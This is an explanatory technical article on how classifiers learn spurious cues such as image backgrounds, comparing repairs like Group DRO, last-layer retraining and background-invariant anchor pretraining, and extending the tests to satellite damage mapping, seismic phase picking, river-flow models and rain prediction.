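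CFKD had the highest accuracy, averaged equally over the groups, in six of nine cases. In one of them, where the label was whether a person was smiling and the cue was the opacity of a watermark, CFKD raised this average from 51.3% to 79.6%. Last-layer retraining reached 57.5% and Group DRO reached 56.3%.

The conditions favoured CFKD, which Bender had helped to develop. Its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. Last-layer retraining had no held-out images and had to reuse eight training images per group. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so the refit had almost nothing to correct. On a set of ovarian follicle images, with 93 images per group for the refit, last-layer retraining reached 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. In one case, on tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

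Software that clusters maps of what influenced each prediction can supply group labels for methods that need them. In Delzer and Bender's tests, this worked well only for the simplest cue, the brightness of a plain background. For the watermark, only 20% of the images that the software placed in one minority group belonged there. In some tissue images, the software picked out an unplanned cue, a black bar that appeared in only one class. A dataset can therefore contain spurious features besides the one a repair targets.

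### How group labels get in through the validation set

Some methods, such as Just Train Twice, need no group labels for training but still depend on them for tuning. If a builder trains a method with 16 combinations of settings and saves the model after each of 100 passes through the data, there are 1,600 candidate models. Choosing the one with the best worst-group accuracy requires a group label for every validation image. This choice can matter more than the choice of method, and Joshi and colleagues report that a poor one, even from carefully chosen ranges of settings, can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points.

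To test the methods without this help, Yang and colleagues also ran them all with no group labels in training or validation. Methods that normally use groups used classes instead, so Group DRO, for example, minimised the loss of the worst class. Two methods became equivalent and gave identical scores on every dataset. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the other methods. Classifier retraining is an older method for unequal class sizes that refits the last layer on class-balanced data.

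| Method, without group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO, applied to classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

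Just Train Twice gained almost nothing on average and did worse than standard training on CelebA and CivilComments. The methods that refit the last layer kept a lead of about six points, much of it from datasets with classes of unequal size, such as CheXpert.

The 89.0% for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds probably still benefits from group information. The method normally refits the last layer on held-out images, and in the Waterbirds validation set each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Drawing equal numbers from each class therefore also balances the groups, even when no group labels are used. Last-layer retraining led classifier retraining by 12.7 points on Waterbirds, but by only 0.1 points on average over the 12 datasets.

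The same even split affects model selection. Ordinary accuracy on this validation set exposes a model that relies only on the background, while the same model would score very well on a random split. Tuning a method on the standard Waterbirds validation set therefore gives it an advantage that it would not get from a random split.

Without group labels, worst-class accuracy is a better guide than overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training on six datasets, not including Waterbirds. The table shows how far each rule's choice fell below the best worst-group accuracy available.

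| Rule for choosing when to stop | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 points | 0.4 points | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 points | 1.3 points | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 points | 30.9 points | 13.7 points | 15.0 points |

This result may not extend to every dataset. Only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so accuracy on the blond class mostly reflects accuracy on blond women. The rule probably works on CelebA because models that do poorly on the rarer class also do poorly on the minority group within it. If both classes are common and the correlation is also strong in the validation data, a model can score highly on each class and still do poorly on both minority groups.

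Group labels are also of little use when the groups are tiny. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the validation set had two images per minority group, so validation accuracy for each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In one case, Group DRO had a worst-group test accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with the error-filled labels from the clustering software. Worse labels are unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably reflects how unreliable model selection was.

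### High worst-group accuracy can come with more false alarms

Worst-group accuracy does not measure *precision*, the share of the model's "waterbird" answers that are correct. Suppose 20 of a survey's 1,000 woodland photographs show seabirds driven inland by a storm.

| | Seabirds found | Landbirds called waterbirds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12 of 20 (60%) | about 10 of 980 (1%) | 55% |
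| After the repair | 18 of 20 (90%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 27% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but nearly three-quarters of the birds reported as seabirds are now landbirds. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a bird compared with having to check a false report.

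### Whether the benchmarks agree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) showed that benchmarks often rank methods in different orders, which they would not do if they measured the same ability. In Yang and colleagues' published scores, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs with 60 classes and six kinds of context. Scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated across methods.

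Some of that disagreement may be noise or a result of the setting. In Yang and colleagues' runs without group labels, last-layer retraining scored highest on NICO++, at 38.0%, but scores there often varied by about four points between runs. NICO++ also has groups with no training examples, so it partly tests a different problem.

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a useful benchmark:

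1. Standard training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to repair.
2. Different methods must get different worst-group scores. Otherwise the benchmark can't rank them.
3. The benchmark must agree most with others that pose a similar problem, and less with those that do not.

The third condition needs a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model in the standard way and another with the groups reweighted, then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

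K = log(probability under the reweighted model / probability under the standard model).

A large K means that discouraging the model from using the correlation helps the worst group. If K is near zero, the group is probably hard for other reasons. K depends on how easily the network can learn the label and the background, as well as on how often the two go together. When Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds, K fell, although the labels and backgrounds went together as often as before.

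The table's third and fourth columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how fast a benchmark's agreement with others falls as their K values move apart, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under standard training | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement per unit of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
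| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNet-9 fails all three conditions. This makes it a poor way to rank repairs but does not affect the background swaps that Xiao and colleagues designed it for. MultiNLI fails the third condition, though the evidence for this is weaker. Bell and colleagues say that K values from image and text networks are not comparable, yet their test for MultiNLI seems to depend on such comparisons. The high score for Waterbirds may also be partly due to Citybirds, a near-copy with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues made and included in the test.

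They suggest computing K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their trial, this gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. But the average gain over using Group DRO on every dataset was only about 0.3 points, so the suggestion is reasonable but little evidence supports it. Their more useful finding may be that four simple methods did consistently well across benchmarks: classifier retraining, reweighting, resampling and Group DRO.

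Errors in a benchmark's labels limit what we can conclude from its scores. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. In Waterbirds the label follows from the species, so placing one species in the wrong class would mislabel all its images. The test set has 5,794 images of 200 species, or about 29 per species. About 640 of the images show waterbirds on land. If one landbird species were wrongly classed as a waterbird, about half its images would fall in this group, making about 14 of the 640 labels wrong. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would then score about 98% on the group. That loss of two points is as large as many of the differences between the best methods.

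### Whether pretrained models still use the background

A model such as CLIP has seen a vast range of captioned images before anyone trains it to classify birds, so it might already recognise a gull in any setting. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with larger and more diverse pretraining datasets. In most of their experiments, pretraining with labels also did better than self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels.

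Pretraining does not remove the problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. With no training on Waterbirds, the models classified each image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Average accuracy was 74.5% for CLIP and 72.4% for SigLIP 2, but worst-group accuracy was only about 51% for both. The low worst-group accuracy could be partly due to the word "waterbird", which is probably rare in captions.

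Fitting a new linear classifier to the models' features gives stronger evidence. With 95% of the training birds on their usual background, worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2. With 100%, it fell to 24.5% and 21.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifiers must have been relying on the background.

The way these models represent a picture helps explain why. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto random scenes and compared the features of the whole picture with the sum of the object's features and the scene's features. On a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction, SigLIP 2 scored about 0.9, CLIP about 0.8, and networks trained on ImageNet labels about 0.7. The background therefore remains a largely separate part of the features, and a new classifier can easily pick it up.

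Their repair, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), removes that part before anyone trains a classifier:

1. Cut out an object and paste it onto many random backgrounds.
2. Run these pictures through the original model and average their features. The backgrounds largely average out, and the result is the object's *anchor*.
3. Paste the same object onto new backgrounds and train the model to produce the anchor for every one of them.
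4. Freeze the model and fit an ordinary linear classifier to its features for the task at hand.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The control model trained on the same pasted pictures as BAP, but with class labels instead of anchors.

| Method | CLIP, 95% on usual background | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with a new linear classifier | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
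| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 91.3% | not tested | 92.2% | not tested |
| Control with the same pictures | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

BAP's advantage over last-layer retraining is that it loses hardly any accuracy when minority examples are absent. When they exist, it is only about one point better. The control shows that the pasted pictures account for much of the gain at 100%, and that the anchors add another 16 to 20 points. Zaazou and Thomas believe this is the first worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds with no minority examples, but Roder and Schweighofer also reported 92.2% in 2026 by swapping backgrounds during training.

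The Waterbirds scores are probably optimistic. BAP's pretraining pictures combine birds and scenes from the same two collections as Waterbirds, so the test pictures closely resemble those used for the repair. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary targets, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, the model still reached 90.2% on pasted pictures, but its worst-group accuracy fell as low as 11.7% on a test that didn't use such pictures.

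With proper anchors, the gains did carry over to real photographs. On pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, a collection of animals photographed in usual and unusual surroundings, BAP improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original models. In a test of telling cars from trucks, it gained 30 points over the original CLIP features, although the pretraining pictures included no trucks. With cut-outs of only 50 different objects, each pasted onto enough backgrounds, accuracy on Waterbirds stayed within three points of the full result. Using boxes around the birds instead of exact outlines lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

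BAP cannot remove a cue that is part of the object, such as gender in the CelebA portraits, and it makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds. The findings concern image encoders, the newest from 2025, and do not show how the multimodal assistants of late 2026 behave, since those add a language model and much further training. Anyone planning to use such an assistant as a classifier can run a background swap on it, because the test needs only pictures and the assistant's answers.

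### Classifiers that model the whole image

An ordinary classifier can stop improving once it can get the right answer from the background. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead use an image generator, which has to learn what the whole picture looks like for each class. To classify a photograph, they add random noise to it and have the generator remove the noise twice, once assuming the picture shows a waterbird and once assuming a landbird. They choose the class that gives the smaller error. For text, they use a language model and choose the class under which the text is most probable.

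They trained every model from scratch and used no group labels, not even for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 55.6% |
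| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier scored highest on all four datasets, but its lead on CelebA was only half a point. On CivilComments its ordinary accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for standard training. On Waterbirds its ordinary accuracy was higher (96.8% against 88.8%), and its worst-group accuracy was about what the other models' results would predict at that level of ordinary accuracy. The gain on Waterbirds may therefore come from learning more from a small training set, not from any special resistance to backgrounds. CelebA and CivilComments give better evidence of resistance to spurious features, because the classifier's worst-group accuracy on them was higher than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

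A generative classifier can still use the background. Suppose a bird's shape is 20 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird, and a forest is 19 times as probable behind a landbird as behind a waterbird. If shape and background are independent within each class and the classes are equally common, the odds for "waterbird" are only 20 to 19. A slight blur in the photograph would change the answer to "landbird". If the training data had no waterbirds on land, the forest would count even more heavily against the right answer.

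Last-layer retraining without group labels scored 31.6% on Waterbirds here and 89.0% in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Pretraining probably explains much of the difference, and the choice of images for retraining may explain some. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods, even when the method and dataset names match.

### What to ask of a claimed repair

Before relying on a published repair, or on one's own, it is worth asking for the following evidence:

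1. **Every use of group labels.** This includes tuning, early stopping and the way someone assembled the validation set. If the builder will have only a random split, the test should use one too.
2. **A fair baseline.** Standard training should start from the same pretrained model and get the same number of trials and the same selection rule.
3. **A control for added data.** If the repair adds images or labels, a second model should receive them without the new method.
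4. **Results for every group on fresh test data.** The report should give the size of each group, the uncertainty in its accuracy and the weights behind any average. It should also give precision at the rate of cases expected in use.
5. **A background swap before and after the repair.** A better worst-group score might come from a better model overall, whereas a swap shows directly whether the background still changes the answer.
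6. **Real photographs from a separate source.** No object or scene used in the repair should appear in the test, and at least one test set should contain no pasted images.
7. **A test on the kind of gap that will occur in use.** If a group is missing from the training data, the test should leave out a comparable group during training and include it in the evaluation.
8. **A search for other cues.** The tester should repeat the audit after the repair, because the model may now rely on a spurious feature that nobody had listed.

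## Finding what plays the part of the background in geophysical data

The boundary between bird and background is visible in a photograph, but a seismogram or a river record has no such outline, so the tester has to work out what could serve as a background. Swapping the background in a photograph is informative because the tester already knows the right answer, since a gull is still a gull in a wood. The same reasoning works on other data if the tester can find a change that should either not affect the answer or shift it in a known direction.

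| Task | Possible cue | Change made in the test | Result expected from a model that does not use the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging damage to a building from satellite images | Damage to the neighbouring buildings | Move the building to another street | The same answer |
| Timing the arrival of earthquake waves | Position in the time window | Shift the window | The same arrival with the same score |
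| Simulating river flow from the weather | Temperature as a sign of the season or of melting snow | Add a brief warm spell without rain | No rise in flow where there is no snow |
| Predicting rain from pressure fields | The edge of the input region, or chance patterns in the record | Train again on a slightly different task | A similar map of important places |

### Damaged streets and intact houses

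After an earthquake or a storm, relief agencies need to know which buildings are damaged. A model compares satellite images from before and after the event and assigns each building one of four damage levels, from undamaged to destroyed. Damage tends to cluster, because neighbouring buildings face the same wind or shaking and often share a type of construction. A model can therefore score well by predicting a building's damage from its surroundings instead of from the building itself.

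Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested nine models for this kind of shortcut. They used xBD, a collection of image pairs from 19 disasters, with 53,850 labelled buildings in its test set. xBD has no group labels, but they could compute them by comparing each building's damage label with those of the other buildings within 64 pixels (about 30 metres).

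| Group | Definition | Test buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 |
| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 |
| Damaged at a different level | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 |
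| Mixed surroundings or no neighbours | All others | 8,852 |

The two isolated groups and the buildings damaged at a different level make up only 3.6% of the test set, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on them.

The nine models were 94% to 96% accurate on concordant buildings, but they missed 32% to 50% of the isolated damaged buildings and called 22% to 43% of the isolated intact ones damaged. Models that did better on one of these isolated groups often did worse on the other, so Guo and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two. The averages ranged from 61% to 67%, while answering "damaged" every time would score 50%. The winner of a well-known contest on this data had the best overall score of the nine but came fifth on this average. With groups of this size, each average has a margin of error of at least 2.6 points either way, so the ranking is uncertain,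 but the drop from the accuracy on concordant buildings is far too large to be chance.

An isolated damaged building may simply be harder to recognise, for example because less debris surrounds it. Guo and colleagues therefore moved buildings. For each direction they took 500 concordant buildings, cut each one out with a rim of four pixels, and pasted it into the before and after images of another scene, on empty ground. At least four labelled buildings stood within 64 pixels of each site, and these were either all intact or all badly damaged. Outside floods, the results were:

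- The models called 73% to 87% of intact buildings damaged after a move into a damaged street.
- They still called only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings damaged after a move into an intact street.
- When the researchers removed the building and filled the gap, the models still found damage at 56% to 89% of the empty sites in damaged streets.

These figures cover seven of the nine models. The other two take building outlines as input, and the paper gives no relocation scores for them, although its conclusion extends the finding to models of that kind.

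The test also lacks the same-class control that Xiao and colleagues used for photographs, which here would mean moving an intact building to another intact street. Pasting alone may therefore have changed some predictions. It is unlikely to explain most of the effect, though, because it would have to make intact buildings look damaged in one kind of street and damaged buildings look intact in the other. The evidence in the buildings themselves also survived the move, since a model given only the building and its four-pixel rim still classified 90% to 91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4% to 5% of the moved intact ones.

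The same narrow-view model missed 38% to 46% of the isolated destroyed buildings, at least six times its miss rate for concordant ones. It made these errors without the neighbours in view, so reliance on the neighbourhood explains only part of why models fail on isolated damage. Isolated destroyed buildings are also rare in the training data, and a single collapsed house may look different from one surrounded by rubble.

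### Two experts, and why composites did not help

The repair keeps the existing model and adds two small networks, which Guo and colleagues call experts:

1. The *tight-crop expert* sees the building and a four-pixel rim, with everything else blacked out.
2. The *swap-trained expert* sees the surroundings as well. In half of its training examples, the program replaces them with the surroundings of another building from the same disaster and keeps the original label. Half of those other buildings are damaged. Training also draws buildings that disagree with their neighbours five times as often as others.
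3. For each damage level, the program multiplies the probabilities from the existing model and the two experts, and it chooses the level with the largest product.

Multiplying the networks' probabilities lets one confident network outweigh two less certain ones. Suppose there were only two levels, and the existing model gave "damaged" a probability of 0.90, the swap-trained expert 0.60 and the tight-crop expert 0.05. The product is 0.027 for "damaged" and 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.038 for "intact", so the combined prediction is "intact". Averaging the three probabilities would favor "damaged", at 0.52.

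| | Existing models alone | With the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on concordant buildings | 94.4% to 96.1% | 94.9% to 96.2% |
| Isolated damaged buildings detected | 50.4% to 67.9% | 58.5% to 65.5% |
| Isolated intact buildings recognised as intact | 57.4% to 77.6% | 68.1% to 79.9% |
| Intact buildings called damaged after a move into a damaged street | 73% to 87% | 27% to 44% |
| Damaged buildings still called damaged after a move into an intact street | 11% to 23% | 42% to 54% |

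Most of the gain on real buildings came from fewer false alarms. Detection of isolated damaged buildings rose for five of the nine models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. An agency looking for the one collapsed house in an intact street would therefore gain less than we would expect from the relocation scores.

Combining any three models tends to help, so Guo and colleagues also ran a control in which they added two ordinary networks, instead of the experts, to a simpler classifier. The overall score rose about as much as it did with the experts, but the average over the two isolated groups stayed at 67%, compared with 70% with the experts. The design of the experts therefore did matter.

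An earlier remedy was to retrain the model on composites that show a single damaged building in an intact scene. A classifier retrained this way identified 88% of the damaged buildings in test composites, while the existing models identified 1% to 6%. On real images, it correctly identified 2.3 percentage points more of the isolated damaged buildings but 2.8 points fewer of the isolated intact ones. It had become slightly more likely to label a building as damaged, and its average accuracy across the two groups did not improve.

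The way the composites were made probably explains this. Each "after" image is a copy of the "before" image with one damaged building blended in, so the building is the only difference between them, and a model can find it by detecting any change at all. This would not work on real image pairs, which also differ in light, season and camera angle. The composites also supply only one of the two missing combinations, since none shows an intact building among damaged ones.

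### When the surroundings belong to the label

In a flood, a building's surroundings are part of what its damage label means. On xBD's damage scale, water around a building can count as minor or major damage even if the walls and roof look untouched, and a building covered by water counts as destroyed. Blacking out the surroundings lowered a classifier's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each damage level equal weight, by 0.09 on floods but only 0.01 on other disasters.

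Guo and colleagues therefore use the existing model alone for floods. When they added the experts for floods too, the scores of five of the nine models fell, by as much as 0.04. The rule is easy to apply because the kind of disaster is known before anyone maps the damage.

Outside floods, the condition of surrounding buildings is still useful evidence of whether a building is damaged, but its reliability varies by event. In xBD, 10% of the damaged buildings in non-flood disasters had mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, the share was 43%, so the surrounding buildings were a weaker guide there.

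### Where an arrival falls in the time window

An earthquake sends out fast P waves and slower S waves, and seismologists use their arrival times at several stations to locate it. A *phase picker* is a neural network that finds these arrivals in a record of ground motion. PhaseNet, one of the most widely used pickers, takes 30 seconds of record at 100 readings per second (*Which picker fits my data?*, 2021). For each reading, it returns one score for a P arrival and one for an S arrival. The software reports an arrival where a score peaks above a chosen threshold.

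Stations record continuously, so a program has to cut the record into windows, and the same arrival may fall at the fifth second of one window and the twenty-fifth of another. If every training window places the arrival at the same point, that position can become a cue. *Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking in the aftershock zone* (2019) describes training windows that all start 5 seconds before an analyst's pick and end 15 seconds after it. A picker trained on such windows could time every arrival in them perfectly by always outputting 5 seconds. The network in that work only sorted windows into P, S and noise. Position could not help it tell P from S because both waves began at the same point, but the network might still have trouble with a wave that began elsewhere in the window.

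Its windows were deliberately long, so that a P window would often contain the start of the S wave and an S window the end of the P wave. Accuracy was 97.4% with 20-second windows and 94.7% with 2.5-second ones. Some of that gain may come from including more of the wave itself, and some from the order of the waves. P waves arrive before S waves from the same earthquake, so the order is fair evidence in most records, but it is less reliable in a busy aftershock sequence, when the P wave of one earthquake can arrive just after the S wave of another.

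Sliding the window along the record tests whether a picker relies on an arrival's position in the window. A picker that doesn't should find the same arrivals with similar scores, with large changes only near the edges, where the window cuts off part of the wave. Park, Beroza and Ellsworth (2022), in *Caution*, warned that pickers can fail this test, that cutting or preprocessing the same record differently can produce different picks, and that a small disturbance of the input can have a large effect. Park, Delbridge and Shelly (2024), in *Making phase-picking neural networks more consistent and interpretable*, add that a pick with a high score may still be unreliable.

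A picker can fail the test because of its network's design, even if it never learned a preferred position from its training data. Many networks shorten the signal by keeping only some of its values, such as every second one. If a layer outputs a spike one value wide, the spike survives when it falls on an even-numbered value and vanishes when it falls on an odd-numbered one. Shifting the window by one hundredth of a second can then change the picker's answer, an effect called *aliasing*.

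An anti-aliasing filter smooths the signal before the network discards values. A simple one replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. If the network keeps only the even-numbered values, a spike of height 1 at an even position leaves 0.5 in one place, and a spike at an odd position leaves 0.25 in each of two places. The total is 0.5 either way, so the spike no longer disappears.

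To fix this, Park and colleagues (2024) put such filters at the layers that shorten and lengthen the signal, and filled each training batch with successively shifted copies of one waveform. The copies vary the signal's position, much as pasting a bird onto many scenes varies the background. On recordings of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California, the shifted batches alone made the scores much more consistent. Adding the filters also made the scores rise with the signal-to-noise ratio. This makes the threshold more useful, because raising it should remove the weakest picks first.

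### Sharp jumps in the seismogram

A picker can also rely on something next to the arrival instead of the arrival. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Sub-Threshold S-Wave Arrivals in Deep Learning Phase Pickers via Shape-Aware Loss*, studied S waves that analysts find obvious but PhaseNet misses. PhaseNet's score for many of them peaked near 0.5, below the 0.7 threshold, and the peak tended to fall too late, towards the point where the shaking suddenly grew stronger.

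Scores tracked during training showed that the network first learned to respond to the sharpest changes in amplitude. This works for P waves, because the amplitude usually jumps when they arrive. But an S wave from a distant earthquake may begin gently, some time before the strong shaking, so the jump marks its arrival only roughly, with an error that varies with distance.

A low peak alone is weak evidence for this cue, because uncertain labels can produce one too. PhaseNet learns from bell-shaped label curves that reach 1 at the analyst's pick, and its loss treats each moment separately. The best score for each moment is then the average of the labels there. If the label curve has a standard deviation of w and the picks for similar waveforms scatter around the true time with a standard deviation of u, the average curve peaks at

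w / √(w² + u²).

With w = 0.1 seconds and u = 0.17 seconds, the peak is about 0.5. Huang and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation without any network. Uncertain label times alone lowered the peak, and a one-sided bias moved it noticeably only when the times were also uncertain. The late position of the peaks is therefore better evidence than their height that the network relies on the amplitude jump.

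Their fix adds a second network during training. It is trained to distinguish real label curves from the picker's output, while the picker is trained to produce curves that the second network cannot distinguish from labels. The number of S arrivals with a peak above 0.7 and a timing error below 0.1 seconds rose by 64%.

However, the spread of the timing errors stayed much the same. The repair mainly raised the scores of picks that were already well timed, with little sign that it moved the others away from the amplitude jump. Lowering the original network's threshold might have recovered some of the same picks, but it would also have let in more false ones. A full-height peak also hides the uncertainty that the low peak showed, which works against the aim of making scores reflect reliability.

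*Divide and conquer* (Park, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) avoids that conflict by using two models. One estimates the probability that there is an arrival, and the other gives a probability distribution over its possible times. *Predictive Distributions as a Data-Driven Indicator for Phase-Pick Confidence* (Park, Stevens and Delbridge, 2026) reports that this distribution is wider for arrivals that are harder to pick, even when the training labels contain no information about quality.

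### Rivers that rise when the air warms

A rainfall–runoff model simulates a river's flow from the weather over its *catchment*, the land that drains into it. The model is often an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes measurements in order and retains information from earlier ones. The inputs here were precipitation, temperature and *potential evapotranspiration*, the water that the air and plants would take up if the supply were unlimited.

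Nothing can be cut out of such a record, so Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, probed the LSTM with isolated impulses. The simplest such test runs the model twice, once on the original inputs and once with a brief pulse added to one of them. The *impulse response* is the difference in simulated flow on each following day, divided by the size of the pulse. If a 3 °C pulse raises the flow two days later from 2.00 to 2.06 millimetres per day, the response at that delay is 0.02 millimetres per day per degree. The response can depend on the season and on how wet the ground is, so the test needs to be repeated under different conditions.

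Physics often determines the direction of a catchment's response, even though nobody knows exactly how large it should be. Where there is little snow, a warm day without rain should increase evaporation and leave the river's flow the same or slightly lower. Bayati and colleagues examined 672 North American catchments in which the LSTM predicted flow well. In over 70% of the rain-dominated ones, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even without rain and made the simulated river respond faster.

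In snowy catchments, where warmth releases water by melting snow, the LSTM often used potential evapotranspiration as a proxy for melting, although evapotranspiration removes water from a catchment. Both rise in spring, so the proxy works as long as the seasons keep their usual pattern.

A network that predicts streamflow may rely on temperature for several reasons. Temperature follows the seasons, and so do many other things that affect flow. Training on snowy and rainy catchments together may lead the network to apply the link between warmth and meltwater in places without snow. The network may also tend to learn simple cues, or temperature can stand in for a variable that drives flow but is missing from the inputs.

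The direction of a model's response to one input can mislead, though, because temperature and potential evapotranspiration normally rise together. Suppose a model adds 2 units of flow for each degree of warming and subtracts 3 for each unit of potential evapotranspiration, and one degree of warming normally raises potential evapotranspiration by one unit. Raising temperature alone by one degree increases the flow by 2 units, but raising both inputs as real warming would lowers it by 1. The model would fail the isolated test even though it responds to real weather in the right direction. A tester should therefore also change related inputs together. Changing one input alone is still useful because it shows how much the model's output depends on each input, which matters if the relationship between them later changes.

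In *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, Kirchner (2026) statistically estimates the impulse response of river flow to precipitation, once from measured flow and once from the model's simulated flow, and compares the two. This doesn't require knowing the right response in advance, because the estimate from measured flow serves as the reference. The comparison can also reveal errors that an overall accuracy score conceals, such as simulated flow that responds too weakly to heavy rain on wet ground. But a match doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism, since coincidental relationships in the measurements that look causal could affect both estimates.

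To repair a model, Bayati and colleagues propose handling the inputs differently, accounting for catchment type during training, and adjusting the model where a known process is missing. Their conference abstract gives no figures for how well these changes work. Repeating the impulse test after any of them will show whether the model's response has changed.

### Rain, pressure and the edge of the map

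When nobody has a particular cue in mind, cues can be found by changing the task slightly and training again, as Tesch, Kollet and Garcke (2021) do in *Variant Approach for Identifying Spurious Relations That Deep Learning Models Learn*. If a place on the map matters for physical reasons, it should still matter in the new task.

Their main example predicts whether more than 1 millimetre of rain will fall on a small target patch in the next three hours. The inputs are the heights of three pressure surfaces in the atmosphere, over a region of 60 × 60 pixels around the patch. Each pixel is about 12.5 kilometres wide, so the region measures about 750 kilometres across. The data come from a computer simulation of Europe's weather and water from 1996 to 2018, with equal numbers of rainy and dry cases. The test has three steps:

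1. **Change the task** in a way that should leave the physical relations as they are, or shift them by a known amount.
2. **Train a new copy of the model** on the changed task, and make a map of how much each pixel matters on average. For the networks, this is a saliency map averaged over many examples.
3. **Compare the new map with the original**, pixel by pixel.

For a pixel with importance a in one map and b in the other, the comparison uses the relative distance

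|a − b| / (|a| + |b| + 0.001).

The researchers marked a pixel as probably spurious if this ratio exceeded 0.5 for any changed version of the task. Ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero, a ratio above 0.5 means that one value is more than three times the other. For example, values of 1 and 2 give 0.33, which leaves the pixel unmarked, while 1 and 4 give 0.60, which marks it. The threshold is a choice that seemed to work for these examples, and a lower one would mark more pixels.

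They used three kinds of change. For *resampling*, they trained ten copies of the model, each on a random 70% of the training data, which is the usual way to check such maps. For *size*, they enlarged the region to 80 × 80 pixels and compared the central part with the original. For *location*, they moved the target patch and its region together, five pixels in each of eight directions.

| Model | Pixels marked by resampling | By the size change | By the location change |
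|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (two convolutional layers) | A few west of the centre | All the bright pixels along the edge | None |
| Larger image network (ResNet-18) | A few | A checkerboard pattern | A few |
| Logistic regression | Large parts of the map | A few | Nearly all |

Resampling missed the bright edge and the checkerboard because it changed only which moments the model trained on. The region's boundary and the network's design stayed the same, so all ten copies produced maps with much the same pattern. Changing the location also missed the edge, because the edge moved with the target. Only enlarging the region moved the edge relative to the target, and that one change was enough to detect it.

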